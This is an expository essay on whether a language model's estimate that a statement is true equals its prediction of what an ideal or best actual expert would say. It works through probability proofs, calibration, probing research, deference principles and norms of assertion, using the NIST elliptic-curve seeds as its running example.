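# Is a Language Model's Estimate of Truth the Same as Its Prediction of an Ideal Expert?

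## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it so much information about the world that people now use language models to find out whether things are true. They can ask a model how likely a statement is to be true, or how likely a perfectly reliable and fully informed person would be to assert it. The deflationary argument holds that the two answers must be the same number, even though the first question is about the world and the second is about a speaker. According to the argument, nobody needs to distinguish between them, with one exception.

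Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the NIST elliptic curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that NIST, the American standards institute, published them in 2000, and that each depends on a seed, an arbitrary-looking number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Before October 2026, a typical non-specialist might well have rejected the statement that the seeds came from English sentences, suspecting that the agency had picked seeds that made the curves weak. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, attributed that fear mostly to non-practitioners. Specialists would have said that the statement was probably true. They relied on Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee credited with the seeds, who remembered running a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise" through a hash function, which turns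 any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. Solinas had tried to recover the exact wording and failed.

The statement is false. Valsorda (2026) rebuilt the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and confirmed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For example, the seed of the curve P-256 was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997. So the person best placed to know had misremembered, and the suspicious amateur who answered "no" was right only by luck.

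In this case, the best actual source and an ideal source give different answers. The best actual source is the most reliable writer, or kind of writer, in a model's training text; here, that is the specialist who says "probably yes". An ideal source is an imagined speaker who knows everything relevant and asserts a statement exactly when it is true; here, that speaker says "no". Suppose a model has learned from everything people wrote about the seeds before the discovery and assigns some probability to the statement. Does that probability describe the typical writer, the best actual source or the ideal source?

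### What a text predictor predicts

The answer depends on how the model works. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a long series of computations called layers. The model then gives a probability to every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

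The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers give the model the opening of a real passage and adjust its parameters slightly so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. A base model has had only this training. The assistants that most people use have also been through fine-tuning, in which people typically rate the model's answers and developers train it further to make highly rated answers more likely.

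A base model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Nothing in the product refers to whether the sentence is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, keep two quantities apart for this reason: the probability of a text, which is how often one should expect to meet it in a body of writing, and the probability that what the text says is true. Their example is a line about swinging swords long ago. A Viking hero in a poem is far likelier to produce it than someone reviewing a coffee maker, and the model's probability for the line is an average over all such possible speakers, weighted by how common each is. The two quantities do not even obey the same arithmetic. The probabilities that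 penguins can fly and that they cannot must add up to 1. The probabilities of meeting those two sentences add up to something tiny, because nearly all text is about other things.

Text probabilities still carry information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues prove that if every speaker picks at random among the sentences she believes, text probabilities alone are enough to determine whether one sentence logically implies another. But the proof requires speakers to be sincere, not correct, so the text reflects their beliefs, which may be false.

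One might hope to get closer to truth with a direct question, by reading off the probability that "yes" follows "Did the seeds come from English sentences?" That is still a probability about text, namely about how such a question tends to continue. Some invented numbers show what it would amount to. Suppose that three quarters of the people who answer this question in writing are amateurs, of whom 20% say yes, and the rest are specialists, of whom 80% say yes. A perfect text predictor gives "yes" a probability of

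0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35

which is neither group's figure, and not the ideal source's 0 either. Now let the prompt suggest that a specialist is answering, so that the weights become 0.1 and 0.9. The probability rises to 0.74. The request for an expert has done its work, and has moved the number away from the truth.

The same request often helps. One well-known prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who researches each answer carefully and avoids common myths. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that the prompt's inventors got better answers with it on questions chosen to attract popular misconceptions. Experts answer such questions correctly where the public does not.

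A prompt cannot guarantee that the model will predict an infallible speaker. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world are written about and the writing ends up in a training set. A user can condition such a predictor only on observations. For example, the user can specify that the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but not that the diamond is there. Similarly, a prompt that announces an infallible speaker gives the model only the announcement, and the model has to infer what sort of text would contain it.

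### Credence, calibration and probes

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. A model's truth estimate is the probability that the model itself assigns to a statement being true. Its source prediction is the probability it assigns to a named or described source asserting the statement.

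A base model may not have a truth estimate at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that a belief is defective simply by being false, whereas a state inside a base model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions of text. On this view a base model may have no beliefs, though later training that rewards truthful answers can create them. Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related inference, that a system's training goal tells us how the system achieves it. For example, natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The two positions may be closer than they look, since Hofweber and colleagues allow that a base model may contain an accurate picture of the world and deny only that inaccuracy would by itself be a fault.

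Whether the word "belief" applies to a model matters less here than whether a single number functions as its credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for such a number by giving models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments), with 16 different prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses to a case, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions put the remaining responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a credence. Because the prompts were instructions, the result applies more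 directly to assistants than to base models.

A set of credences is calibrated if, for each probability x, a share x of the statements given that probability are true. If a calibrated model gives 0.8 to a thousand statements, about 800 of them are true. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. If half the statements in a list are true, a model that gives 0.5 to every one is calibrated, but its credences don't help anyone distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Calibration also depends on what the probabilities are about. In the invented example above, a predictor that gives "yes" 0.35 is perfectly calibrated about text, since 35% of written answers are "yes", but it may be badly calibrated about the world.

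A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute. It does not take the prompt as input. Herrmann and Levinstein liken probing to telling from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. They also point out that researchers need statements whose truth nobody seriously doubts to train or test a probe. Such statements are also accepted by the scientific community and easy to verify online, so a probe that scores well may be detecting any of these properties.

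### The deflationary argument

If being true and being what the best-informed speaker would say are so hard to separate, perhaps there is nothing to separate. The deflationary argument makes this thought precise. For a statement S:

1. The model has a truth estimate for S, a single credence that S is true.
2. An ideal source knows everything relevant to S and asserts S exactly when S is true.
3. The model is certain that the source in question is ideal in this sense.
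4. The model's probabilities are coherent: if the model is certain that two claims are both true or both false, it gives them the same probability.
5. So the model's source prediction for the ideal source equals its truth estimate.
6. On questions that some writer could settle, the best actual source answers as an ideal source would, or near enough, and the model predicts it accordingly.

Distinguishing the model's estimate of truth from its prediction of the best source is necessary only where the model knows more than any writer could.

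The equality in step 5 can be proved in a line or two of probability theory, and it concerns an imagined speaker. Real writers enter the argument only with premise 6. The equality also doesn't make a model's estimates accurate. A model that had absorbed the specialists' view of the seeds might have given the English-sentence story a probability of 0.75. If coherent, it would also have given 0.75 to an ideal source's endorsing that story, and both numbers would have been far from the truth.

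The seeds also show that the exception, which concerns what a writer could know, is ambiguous about what "could" means. Nobody had written down the right answer, but nothing prevented a human from finding it. Valsorda remarks that off-the-shelf software can now do the necessary curve calculations in minutes. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the answer in under half an hour, after an employee posed the problem without mentioning the story about a passphrase. If the exception covers only questions that no human could ever settle, it is narrow and excludes this case. Premise 6 then fails, because the best actual source was wrong. If the exception covers every question that no writer has in fact settled, premise 6 is safer, but the exception is very large.

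Even plain text prediction might teach a model things that no human expert knows. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical model trained on records of astronomical observations. The model could learn a cycle in the records that no astronomer had noticed, and it would then be better than any astronomer at predicting what astronomers will write down next.

### Where the argument comes from

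The argument draws on a debate about probes. In 2022 Collin Burns, who led the work on a method for finding truth in a model's activations without labelled examples, considered what the method would find in a model that knew more than people do. Burns expected such a model to represent only a few truth-like properties, among them "what a human would say" and "what the model believes". On a question that only the model can answer, the human answer should fall to about 50/50, while the model's belief should stay confident. Researchers could use such questions to identify which property was which.

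The proposal places the difference in what the model knows and people do not, which is also the exception the deflationary argument makes. But the proposal assumes that people who lack the answer are undecided. In the case of the seeds, the specialists leaned firmly towards a false story, so a confident answer to a question like that would not have identified the model's own belief.

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, objected on other grounds. They doubted that the truth-like properties would be few, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text. In a discussion of the paper, they added that the speakers a model simulates need not be human. A very capable model might simulate another system with as much knowledge as its own, whose answers would not fall to 50/50 on hard questions.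 This was a conceptual argument about future models, separate from their experiments with probes on models of the time.

A simulated speaker who knows everything the model knows is a step towards the ideal source, but it makes the model's own beliefs harder to identify because its answers look just like them. A deflationist would reply that if the answers are the same, it doesn't matter which one has found. The DeepMind researchers also had an answer to this argument. They said that a model may simulate several well-informed speakers who agree on everything people can check but disagree about an important prediction. Someone who cares only about getting true answers still has to choose between those speakers.

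If the deflationary argument holds, asking a model for an ideal expert's view is as good as asking it for the truth, and a developer who has trained a model to give that view doesn't need to search its activations for a separate belief. If the argument holds only for the ideal expert and not for the best actual expert, the developer may have a model that repeats specialists' mistakes on the questions where a user has nobody better to ask.

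## The mathematical argument that the two estimates are equal

The argument that the two estimates are equal rests on two short proofs, one about what a perfect source asserts and one about what a better-informed source believes. Both proofs are sound, but it is an open question whether their conditions hold for a language model and the people whose writing it learned from.

Let T be the truth value of a statement S: 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false. An information set is everything that someone has to go on in judging a statement. Call the model's information set G and the source's H. For a language model, G covers whatever the model retained from training, together with the prompt. Then

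p = P(T = 1 | G) is the model's truth estimate

q = P(T = 1 | H) is the source's credence

G determines the value of p. The model usually has no access to H, so q is uncertain for it, like tomorrow's temperature. Using the same P in both lines assumes that the model and the source would arrive at the same credence if they had the same information.

### A source that is always right

Let A be 1 if the source asserts S and 0 if the source denies it. Suppose that the source always answers and is always right. Then A and T are the same number in every possible situation, so

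P(A = 1 | G) = P(T = 1 | G) = p

The source could assert S when S is true or when S is false. The probability that S is true and the source asserts it is p, the model's credence in S, because the source asserts every truth. The probability that S is false and the source asserts it is 0. A model that gives S a credence of 0.7 must therefore assign a probability of 0.7 to the source asserting S, however little the model knows about the subject.

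Real sources make mistakes. Suppose that the source denies a share a of the true statements and asserts a share b of the false ones. The source prediction becomes

P(A = 1 | G) = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If p is 0.9 and the source errs 5% of the time in each direction, the source prediction is 0.86. The gap between the source prediction and p cannot exceed the larger of the two error rates, so the two are nearly equal when the source is nearly perfect. This is the strongest support for the deflationist's premise that the best actual source answers as an ideal source would, "or near enough". But a and b have to be the error rates for statements like S, given everything the model knows about S. Cryptographers may be right about 95% of the questions in their field but wrong about nearly all those that depend on one colleague's memory.

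Errors can also cancel out. If p is 0.9, a is 0.05 and b is 0.45, the formula gives 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, so the source prediction equals the truth estimate even though the source asserts almost half of all falsehoods. A match between the two numbers on one statement is therefore poor evidence that the source is reliable.

The two estimates also differ when the source is sometimes silent. If a source never errs but says nothing about a quarter of the truths it knows, a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 should expect the source to assert it with probability 0.675. How often a source speaks depends on its assertion rule, which determines whether it says yes, no or nothing at a given credence.

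Finally, G must be the same on both sides of the equation. A user who wants a source prediction has to mention a source in the prompt, and the mention may be evidence about S. If most passages that quote a doctor on a health rumour come from articles debunking it, quoting a doctor in the prompt is evidence against the rumour. A model that answers 0.4 to the bare question and 0.3 to the question about the doctor may therefore be coherent, because the two prompts contain different information.

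### A source that knows more than the model

An expert who is uncertain can still satisfy an equality, provided that she has all the model's information. If H contains everything in G, then

E[q | G] = p

Here E is the expected value, the average of the values q might take, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. In words, the model's truth estimate equals the credence it expects the expert to have.

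For the proof, list everything the expert's information might turn out to be: h₁, h₂ and so on. Exactly one item on the list is correct, and each includes G. By the definition of an expected value,

E[q | G] = Σ P(hᵢ | G) × P(T = 1 | hᵢ)

Because hᵢ already includes G, P(T = 1 | hᵢ) is the same as P(T = 1 | hᵢ and G). So each product in the sum is the probability, given G, that S is true and the expert's information is hᵢ. Adding these products over the whole list gives p, the probability that S is true given G. This is called the law of total expectation, or the tower property.

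Suppose that the model is at 0.7. An expert knows everything the model knows and is about to see the result of one more test. A positive result will take her to 0.9 and a negative result to 0.5, and the two results are equally likely. Her expected credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Counting cases shows why the average has to come out this way. Take 1,000 statements on which the model is rightly at 0.7:

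| Test result | Statements | True | False | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.9 (expert) |
| Negative | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.5 (expert) |
| Not yet seen | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0.7 (model) |

The test sorts the 700 true statements into two groups but cannot change how many there are. Suppose the model predicted that the expert would end at 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average would be 0.75, which implies 750 true statements, while the model's own credence implies 700. The model should then raise its credence to 0.75 before anyone runs the test.

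The same balance holds for data a statistician has yet to collect. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst comparing two hypotheses about a series of trials. The first is that the chance of success is exactly one half, and the second is that it could be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the second hypothesis a probability of about 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise that to 0.90, while a failure would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two values, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 0.84, and it would be the same if the analyst imagined the next 100 billion trials instead of the next one.

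The average is therefore the same however much more the expert knows. Extra knowledge only spreads her possible credences further apart. An ideal source is the extreme case of a better-informed one. Its credence will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so the average is still 0.7.

However, an average gives less information than a full forecast. In the example, the model's average for the expert's credence is 0.7, but the model is certain that her actual credence will be something else. The average also doesn't determine what she will say. If she says yes only when her credence is above 0.8, the model should assign a probability of one half to her saying yes.

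The balance also depends on how people revise their credences. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Metodiev and colleagues prove that any updating method that keeps the balance for every possible event must agree with Bayes' rule, except on outcomes with probability zero. A source who updates differently may keep the balance on one question by luck, but not on all of them.

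### Information and judgment

The proof needs H to contain G for only one step, in which adding G to hᵢ changes nothing. That step would still work if the expert lacked some of the model's information, as long as the missing information had no bearing on S given what she already knew. For example, a cryptographer judging a claim about encryption doesn't need to know what the model knows about cooking. This weaker condition is much easier to meet, but it still rules out an expert who is missing one relevant fact.

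The proof also requires the expert to reason from her information as the model would. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) considers why someone would defer to a weather forecaster, that is, set his own credence by hers. He may think that "she's got all the information that I have—and more", but he must also trust the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data, but her credence in rain is no longer what the data support. In the notation above, her credence is not P(T = 1 | H) for the P that the model uses, so the proof does not apply to her.

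Assuming a common P is harmless for an imaginary expert but doubtful for a real one. Philosophers often simplify the theory of deference by assuming that every candidate expert started from the same prior probabilities and then conditioned on her evidence. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) remark in *Deference Done Better* that this is simply wrong if the expert is meant to be the smartest person in the room, whoever that is. The best actual source in a model's training text is an expert of this kind.

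Philosophers have studied these conditions most closely where the expert is one's own future self. According to the Reflection principle, if a person supposes that she will later have credence r in a statement, her credence in it on that supposition should be r. Her current credence should therefore equal her expected future credence. Briggs (2009) proves in *Distorted Reflection* that the principle holds for an idealised reasoner who is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will respond to it by conditioning.

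Without that certainty, Reflection can give absurd advice. Briggs discusses a diner who is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti at one dinner in ten, so she knows that her future credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. She should not adopt that credence while she is eating the spaghetti. Her future self will lack some of the information she has now, so H does not contain G.

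In another case, the judgment is at fault. Someone is 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and she knows he is persuasive enough to make her certain of whatever he reports. Her credence in heads, conditional on becoming certain of it, should be 0.95, which is the 0.90 chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.10 for a lucky guess. Briggs gives a general formula that corrects the future credence by subtracting the amount by which one expects it to be too high. Someone who expects to be slightly overconfident should therefore depart only slightly from Reflection. This gives the deflationist some support, because a small failure in the conditions leaves the two estimates nearly equal.

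Reflection requires more than matching averages, which matters when choosing a source to consult. For example, a model might consider two possibilities, X and Y, equally likely, while a source gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever one is actual and 0.8 to the other. The model's expected value for the source's credence in X is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as its own credence. Dorst and colleagues use this case to show that the averages can match even for an anti-expert, someone whose opinions reliably point away from the truth.

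The anti-expert fails Reflection. If the model supposes that her credence in X is 0.8, it should be certain that X is false, but Reflection requires it to adopt 0.8. The better-informed expert with the extra test passes. If the model supposes that she ended at 0.9, it should go to 0.9, because 450 of the 500 statements in that group are true. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that a source who passes for each statement separately also passes when the model learns all her credences at once, except in one contrived family of cases. Modest experts, who doubt whether their own opinions deserve deference, raise a separate difficulty for Reflection.

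### When the model knows more than the writer

The model can also have more information than the writer. Suppose the writer's credence in S is 0.3, and the model has all of her information plus evidence she lacks, which puts its own credence at 0.95. If the model's information also includes her credence, then E[q | G] is 0.3 while p is 0.95. The two estimates differ by 0.65 even though neither the writer nor the model has made a mistake.

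The tower property still holds here, but in the other direction. Suppose the writer has met 1,000 statements that look alike to her, of which 300 are true. The missing evidence exists for 200 of them, and 190 of those are true. Of the other 800, 110 are true. The model will assign a credence of 0.95 to each of the 200 and about 0.14 to each of the 800, which averages 0.3 over the whole list. The writer should therefore expect the model's credence in these statements to equal her own on average, but the model should not expect the same of hers.

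Writers on AI safety call this law "conservation of expected evidence." The Alignment Forum's wiki entry of that name adds that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The writer is in this position, with a 20% chance of a jump from 0.3 to 0.95 and an 80% chance of a fall to 0.14.

Elga proposes a way to keep using an expert who is missing something. His forecaster gives rain a probability of 5%, because she is unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should not adopt her 5%, and he should not ignore her either. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru. If X is the extra information, the rule is

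P(T = 1 | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(T = 1 | X)

Under the rule, the model must predict what the writer in the example would believe if she had the model's evidence. That prediction is 0.95, so the two estimates are equal again. But the training text contains nothing by this hypothetical writer, only text by the actual writer, whose estimate is 0.3.

In practice, neither information set is likely to contain the other. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot can converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Hardly any writer could do the same. Even within one subject, a model may pool the knowledge of many writers. But every writer has seen and heard things that nobody wrote down. When the model and a writer each have relevant information that the other lacks, neither proof guarantees anything about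 the model's prediction of that writer.

### What ordinary training produces

So far p has been the credence that the model's information supports. Pre-training aims at something else. For each token, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a share m of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and the rest with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability x has an average loss of

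−m log x − (1 − m) log(1 − x)

which is lowest when x equals m. The best text predictor reports how often people write "yes".

Abreu and colleagues write this frequency as a sum over writers. Each term is the probability that a given writer wrote the passage so far, times the probability that she would continue it in a given way. They stress that a model trained like this imitates a group and not any one person in it.

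Suppose that 60% of writers are truthful, in the strong sense that they assert S exactly when it is true, and that the other 40% always deny S. The model's credence in S is 0.9, and knowing which kind of writer it is reading would not change that credence. The predicted rate of assertion is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54

By itself, an output of 0.54 looks like near-indecision about S. A model that assigns S a probability of 0.54 and has learned only from truthful writers could produce the same output. Anyone who knows that the share of truthful writers is 0.6 can divide by it and recover 0.9, but a user who sees only the output does not know that share.

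Conditioning on a truthful writer also restores 0.9, since it removes the second term and raises the first weight to 1. Without a reliable label, the model must infer the type of writer from the passage. Suppose truthful writers always get easy facts right and deniers get each one right half the time. After one correct easy fact, the probability that the writer is truthful rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the predicted rate of assertion rises to about 0.68. The predicted rate is 0.77 after two correct facts and 0.88 after five. With more, it approaches 0.9, the highest value that the model's information about S allows.

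Next-token training rewards this kind of inference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which each text makes two claims, chosen at random to be either both accurate or both corrupted. A model that uses the first claim to infer which kind of text it is reading can predict the second claim better, which lowers its loss. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reports training a small network on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. Each document had a single author, who belonged to one of three types with different beliefs. The network learned to encode the author's type in its activations, and it could imitate one author at a time when given a suitable opening.

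In both experiments, the groups of writers were fixed in advance. In ordinary text nobody has sorted the writers, and the seemingly truthful ones may have something other than truth in common. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) treats each writer as a combination of beliefs and style. For instance, the BBC believes that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. The paper's hypothesis is that models learn a "truthful persona" shared by many such writers. Whether that persona represents actual truth or surface features of truthful text is treated as a separate question. If the model has conditioned on formal prose instead of truthfulness, and 80% of formal writers are truthful while the rest deny S, its prediction is 0.72. If the formal writers all share one false belief, the prediction can be arbitrarily far from p.

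Developers could instead change the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes data that distinguish statements of fact from records that somebody said something. Records of what two people said can both be true even if the people contradict each other, but a fact has to fit with everything else, including measurements, deductions and what other people report. Developers could ask such a model about S directly, without first finding the right speaker. The paper also gives a reason to expect the model to use facts in its predictions, since one fact about a chemical compound can explain what many different people write about it.

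### Why calibration is not enough

Checking that the model and the source are both calibrated is not enough to replace these conditions, because calibration is a property of a whole list of probabilities, while the deflationary argument needs the two estimates to be equal for each statement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) does give good evidence that base models are typically calibrated about the next token.

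Three sources can all be perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 statements in the table, 700 of which are true, and still give different credences to every statement. The first is a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always gives the base rate of 0.7, like the model that gave 0.5 to everything. The second is an expert who gives 0.9 to half of the statements and 0.5 to the other half. The third is an ideal source that gives 1 to the true statements and 0 to the false ones. All three have an average credence of 0.7.

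The base-rate forecaster, the expert and the ideal source are equally well calibrated, but other measures can distinguish them. One is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a credence and the truth value, so lower is better. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.21, the expert 0.17 and the ideal source 0.

The writer, who estimated 0.3, and the model, which estimated 0.95, were also both calibrated. Exactly 30% of her 1,000 statements were true, as were 95% of the 200 for which the model had extra evidence. Their estimates still differed because the model had information the writer lacked.

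A theorem in the same work by Nakkiran and colleagues helps explain why training can produce calibration alone. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated exactly when no correction of a certain simple kind would reduce the model's loss. One such correction lowers the confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%, because answers given with 70% confidence have been right only 60% of the time. These corrections depend only on the model's confidence, not on the evidence behind it. They cannot improve the base-rate forecaster, whose 0.7 is right on average and who would have to look at the test results to do better.

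### Ideal source or best actual source

Somebody who claims that a model's truth estimate equals its prediction of the best source has to choose what "best" means.

If the best source is an ideal one, the two estimates must be equal. But this source is defined as one that states the truth, and nobody has a record of what it wrote, so developers cannot train a model to imitate it or check a prediction against its statements. The equality is still useful because a user can ask a coherent model either whether a claim is true or whether the ideal source would say it is, and get the same estimate.

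If the best source is the most reliable writer in the training text, transcripts exist, and researchers can test whether a model predicts them. The claim that the two estimates are equal can then be false, because it depends on whether that writer had all the relevant information the model has, reasoned well from it and wrote down her conclusions.

The better-informed expert seems to fall between the two. She can be uncertain and even wrong, so she is more like a real person than an ideal source is. But the proof defines her relative to the model, as someone who has all the relevant information the model has. Whether any actual writer fits that description depends on the question, and it can change even when the writer's views do not.

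The two estimates could have diverged in the case of the elliptic-curve seeds. If 80% of specialists (again using the invented figure) would have endorsed the story about English sentences, a model that had learned only what specialists wrote might reasonably have given the story a credence of 0.8, equal to its prediction of a specialist's answer. If the model had then reconstructed the seeds from a random number generator and the computer's clock, its estimate that the story was true would have fallen almost to 0, but its prediction of what the specialists had already written should have stayed at 0.8.

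## What experts say compared with what they believe

The proof about better-informed experts equates the model's credence with the credence it expects an expert to have. But training text contains mostly statements and few credences. An expert's assertion rule determines which statements they make given their credences. Two experts with the same credences but different assertion rules will write different things, so a model that predicts both correctly will give them different source predictions for the same statement.

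In the earlier example, the expert starts at the model's credence of 0.7, and her next test result will move her to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Suppose she says yes if her credence is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and nothing otherwise. She will then say yes after a positive result and nothing after a negative one, so the probability that she asserts the statement is 0.5. If she speaks, she says yes, so the probability that she asserts it given that she speaks is 1. Both probabilities differ from the model's credence of 0.7.

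The expert's published answers don't show when she stayed silent, so a model trained on them learns a probability of 1 that she says yes. Someone who hears her say yes should assign the statement a probability of 0.9, and someone who knows that she studied the question and kept quiet should assign it 0.5. She has not misled anyone, but it would be a mistake to treat the probability that she says yes as the probability that the statement is true.

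Other rules produce other figures from the same evidence:

| Assertion rule | Says yes | Says no | Says nothing | Yes, given that she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes above 0.8, no below 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Yes above 0.95, no below 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | She never speaks |
| Yes at 0.5 or above, otherwise no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes with a probability equal to her credence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

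### Rules that restore equality

Thresholds don't matter if the expert always becomes certain, as an ideal source does, because under any sensible rule the expert says yes at a credence of 1 and no at a credence of 0.

Even if the expert speaks only when she is certain, her answers may not match the model's 0.7. Suppose she becomes certain that 400 of the 700 true statements are true and that 100 of the 300 false ones are false, and says nothing about the other 500. She never makes a mistake, but the probability that she says yes is 0.4, and 80% of her answers are yes. That second figure would be 70% only if she were silent about the same proportion of truths as of falsehoods.

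An uncertain expert can restore equality by saying yes with probability equal to her credence, as in the last row of the table. At 0.9 she says yes nine times out of ten, and at 0.5 she says yes half the time, so the overall probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If she always answers, this is the only rule that works for every expert who has the model's information. One such expert has learned nothing new, so her credence is exactly p, and she must say yes with probability p to match. Since p could be any probability, the rule must hold at every credence. A different rule may match for a particular expert by coincidence.

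An expert who wanted to be right would always give the answer she thought more likely, rather than say yes with a probability equal to her credence. With a credence of 0.9, she would be right 90% of the time by always saying yes and only 82% of the time by randomising. A crowd could produce the same frequencies without anyone randomising. Suppose many experts share a credence of 0.7, and each says yes only if that credence is above a personal threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 70% of the crowd will say yes. But there is no obvious reason why writers' thresholds should be spread so evenly.

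The expert could also state her credence as a number. The model should then give equal probabilities to "90%" and "50%", which average to 70%. This method requires the expert to report her credence honestly. It also requires the user to average over all the numbers the model might produce, because a single sample will be either 90% or 50%. If the expert publishes only her confident estimates, the average will be too high as well.

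Writers can show roughly how sure they are without giving a number. Words like "probably" and "I think" commit them less strongly to a claim than a bare yes, and some specialists would have used such a hedge by saying that the elliptic-curve seeds "probably" came from English sentences. A user who looks only at the probability of "yes" loses that information.

### The lottery

Lotteries cast doubt on a threshold rule's implication that a speaker is at least as likely to assert a more probable statement as a less probable one. Suppose that a fair lottery has sold a million tickets and the draw has taken place, but neither a ticket holder nor her friend has seen the result. The friend's credence that her ticket lost is 0.999999, yet it still seems wrong for him to tell her flatly, "Your ticket did not win." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits the argument to philosopher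 Timothy Williamson and explains that selling more tickets makes no difference, because no probability below 1 seems enough to justify the assertion.

Suppose the friend then reads the winning number in a newspaper that misprints one result in a thousand. He will tell people the number, although his credence in it is only 0.999. No credence threshold for assertion would let him state the winning number but not "Your ticket did not win", because he is more confident that the ticket lost. A model that predicted his speech well would give a high probability to the winning number, even though that claim is less certain. For "Your ticket did not win", its source prediction could be close to 0 while its truth estimate was close to 1.

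Some philosophers deny that the flat statement about the ticket is always improper. Others have held that how assertable a claim is depends on its probability, but Sam Carter argues that this view leads to systematically wrong predictions. Carter proposes instead that it depends on how normal the claim is among the situations the evidence leaves open, where normality depends on the expectations the evidence supports.

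### When an assertion is proper

Williamson explains the lottery case by proposing that people should assert only what they know. The friend is very likely to be right that the ticket lost, but does not know it. This rule also explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any claim. The philosopher Jason Stanley proposes a stricter rule that requires certainty based on the best possible evidence. Vollet (2020) defends a similar view in which the standard for certainty depends on the context.

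Critics reply that these rules forbid assertions that seem proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who tells a friend that she has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Her statement is false, so she did not know it, but it was the right thing to say. Such cases favour a justification rule, which requires only good grounds for believing the claim. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, a chapter on Williamson's work, also concludes that any such limits on assertion concern justification. A third proposal, the belief rule, says that people should assert only what they believe. It seems too lax by itself, since it would allow someone to assert a hunch.

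The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher, Stella, who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution, and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The justification rule permits her to say this, but the belief rule forbids it. A model that predicted Stella's private credence would give a worse answer than one that predicted what she teaches. What experts say can therefore be a better guide to the truth than what they believe.

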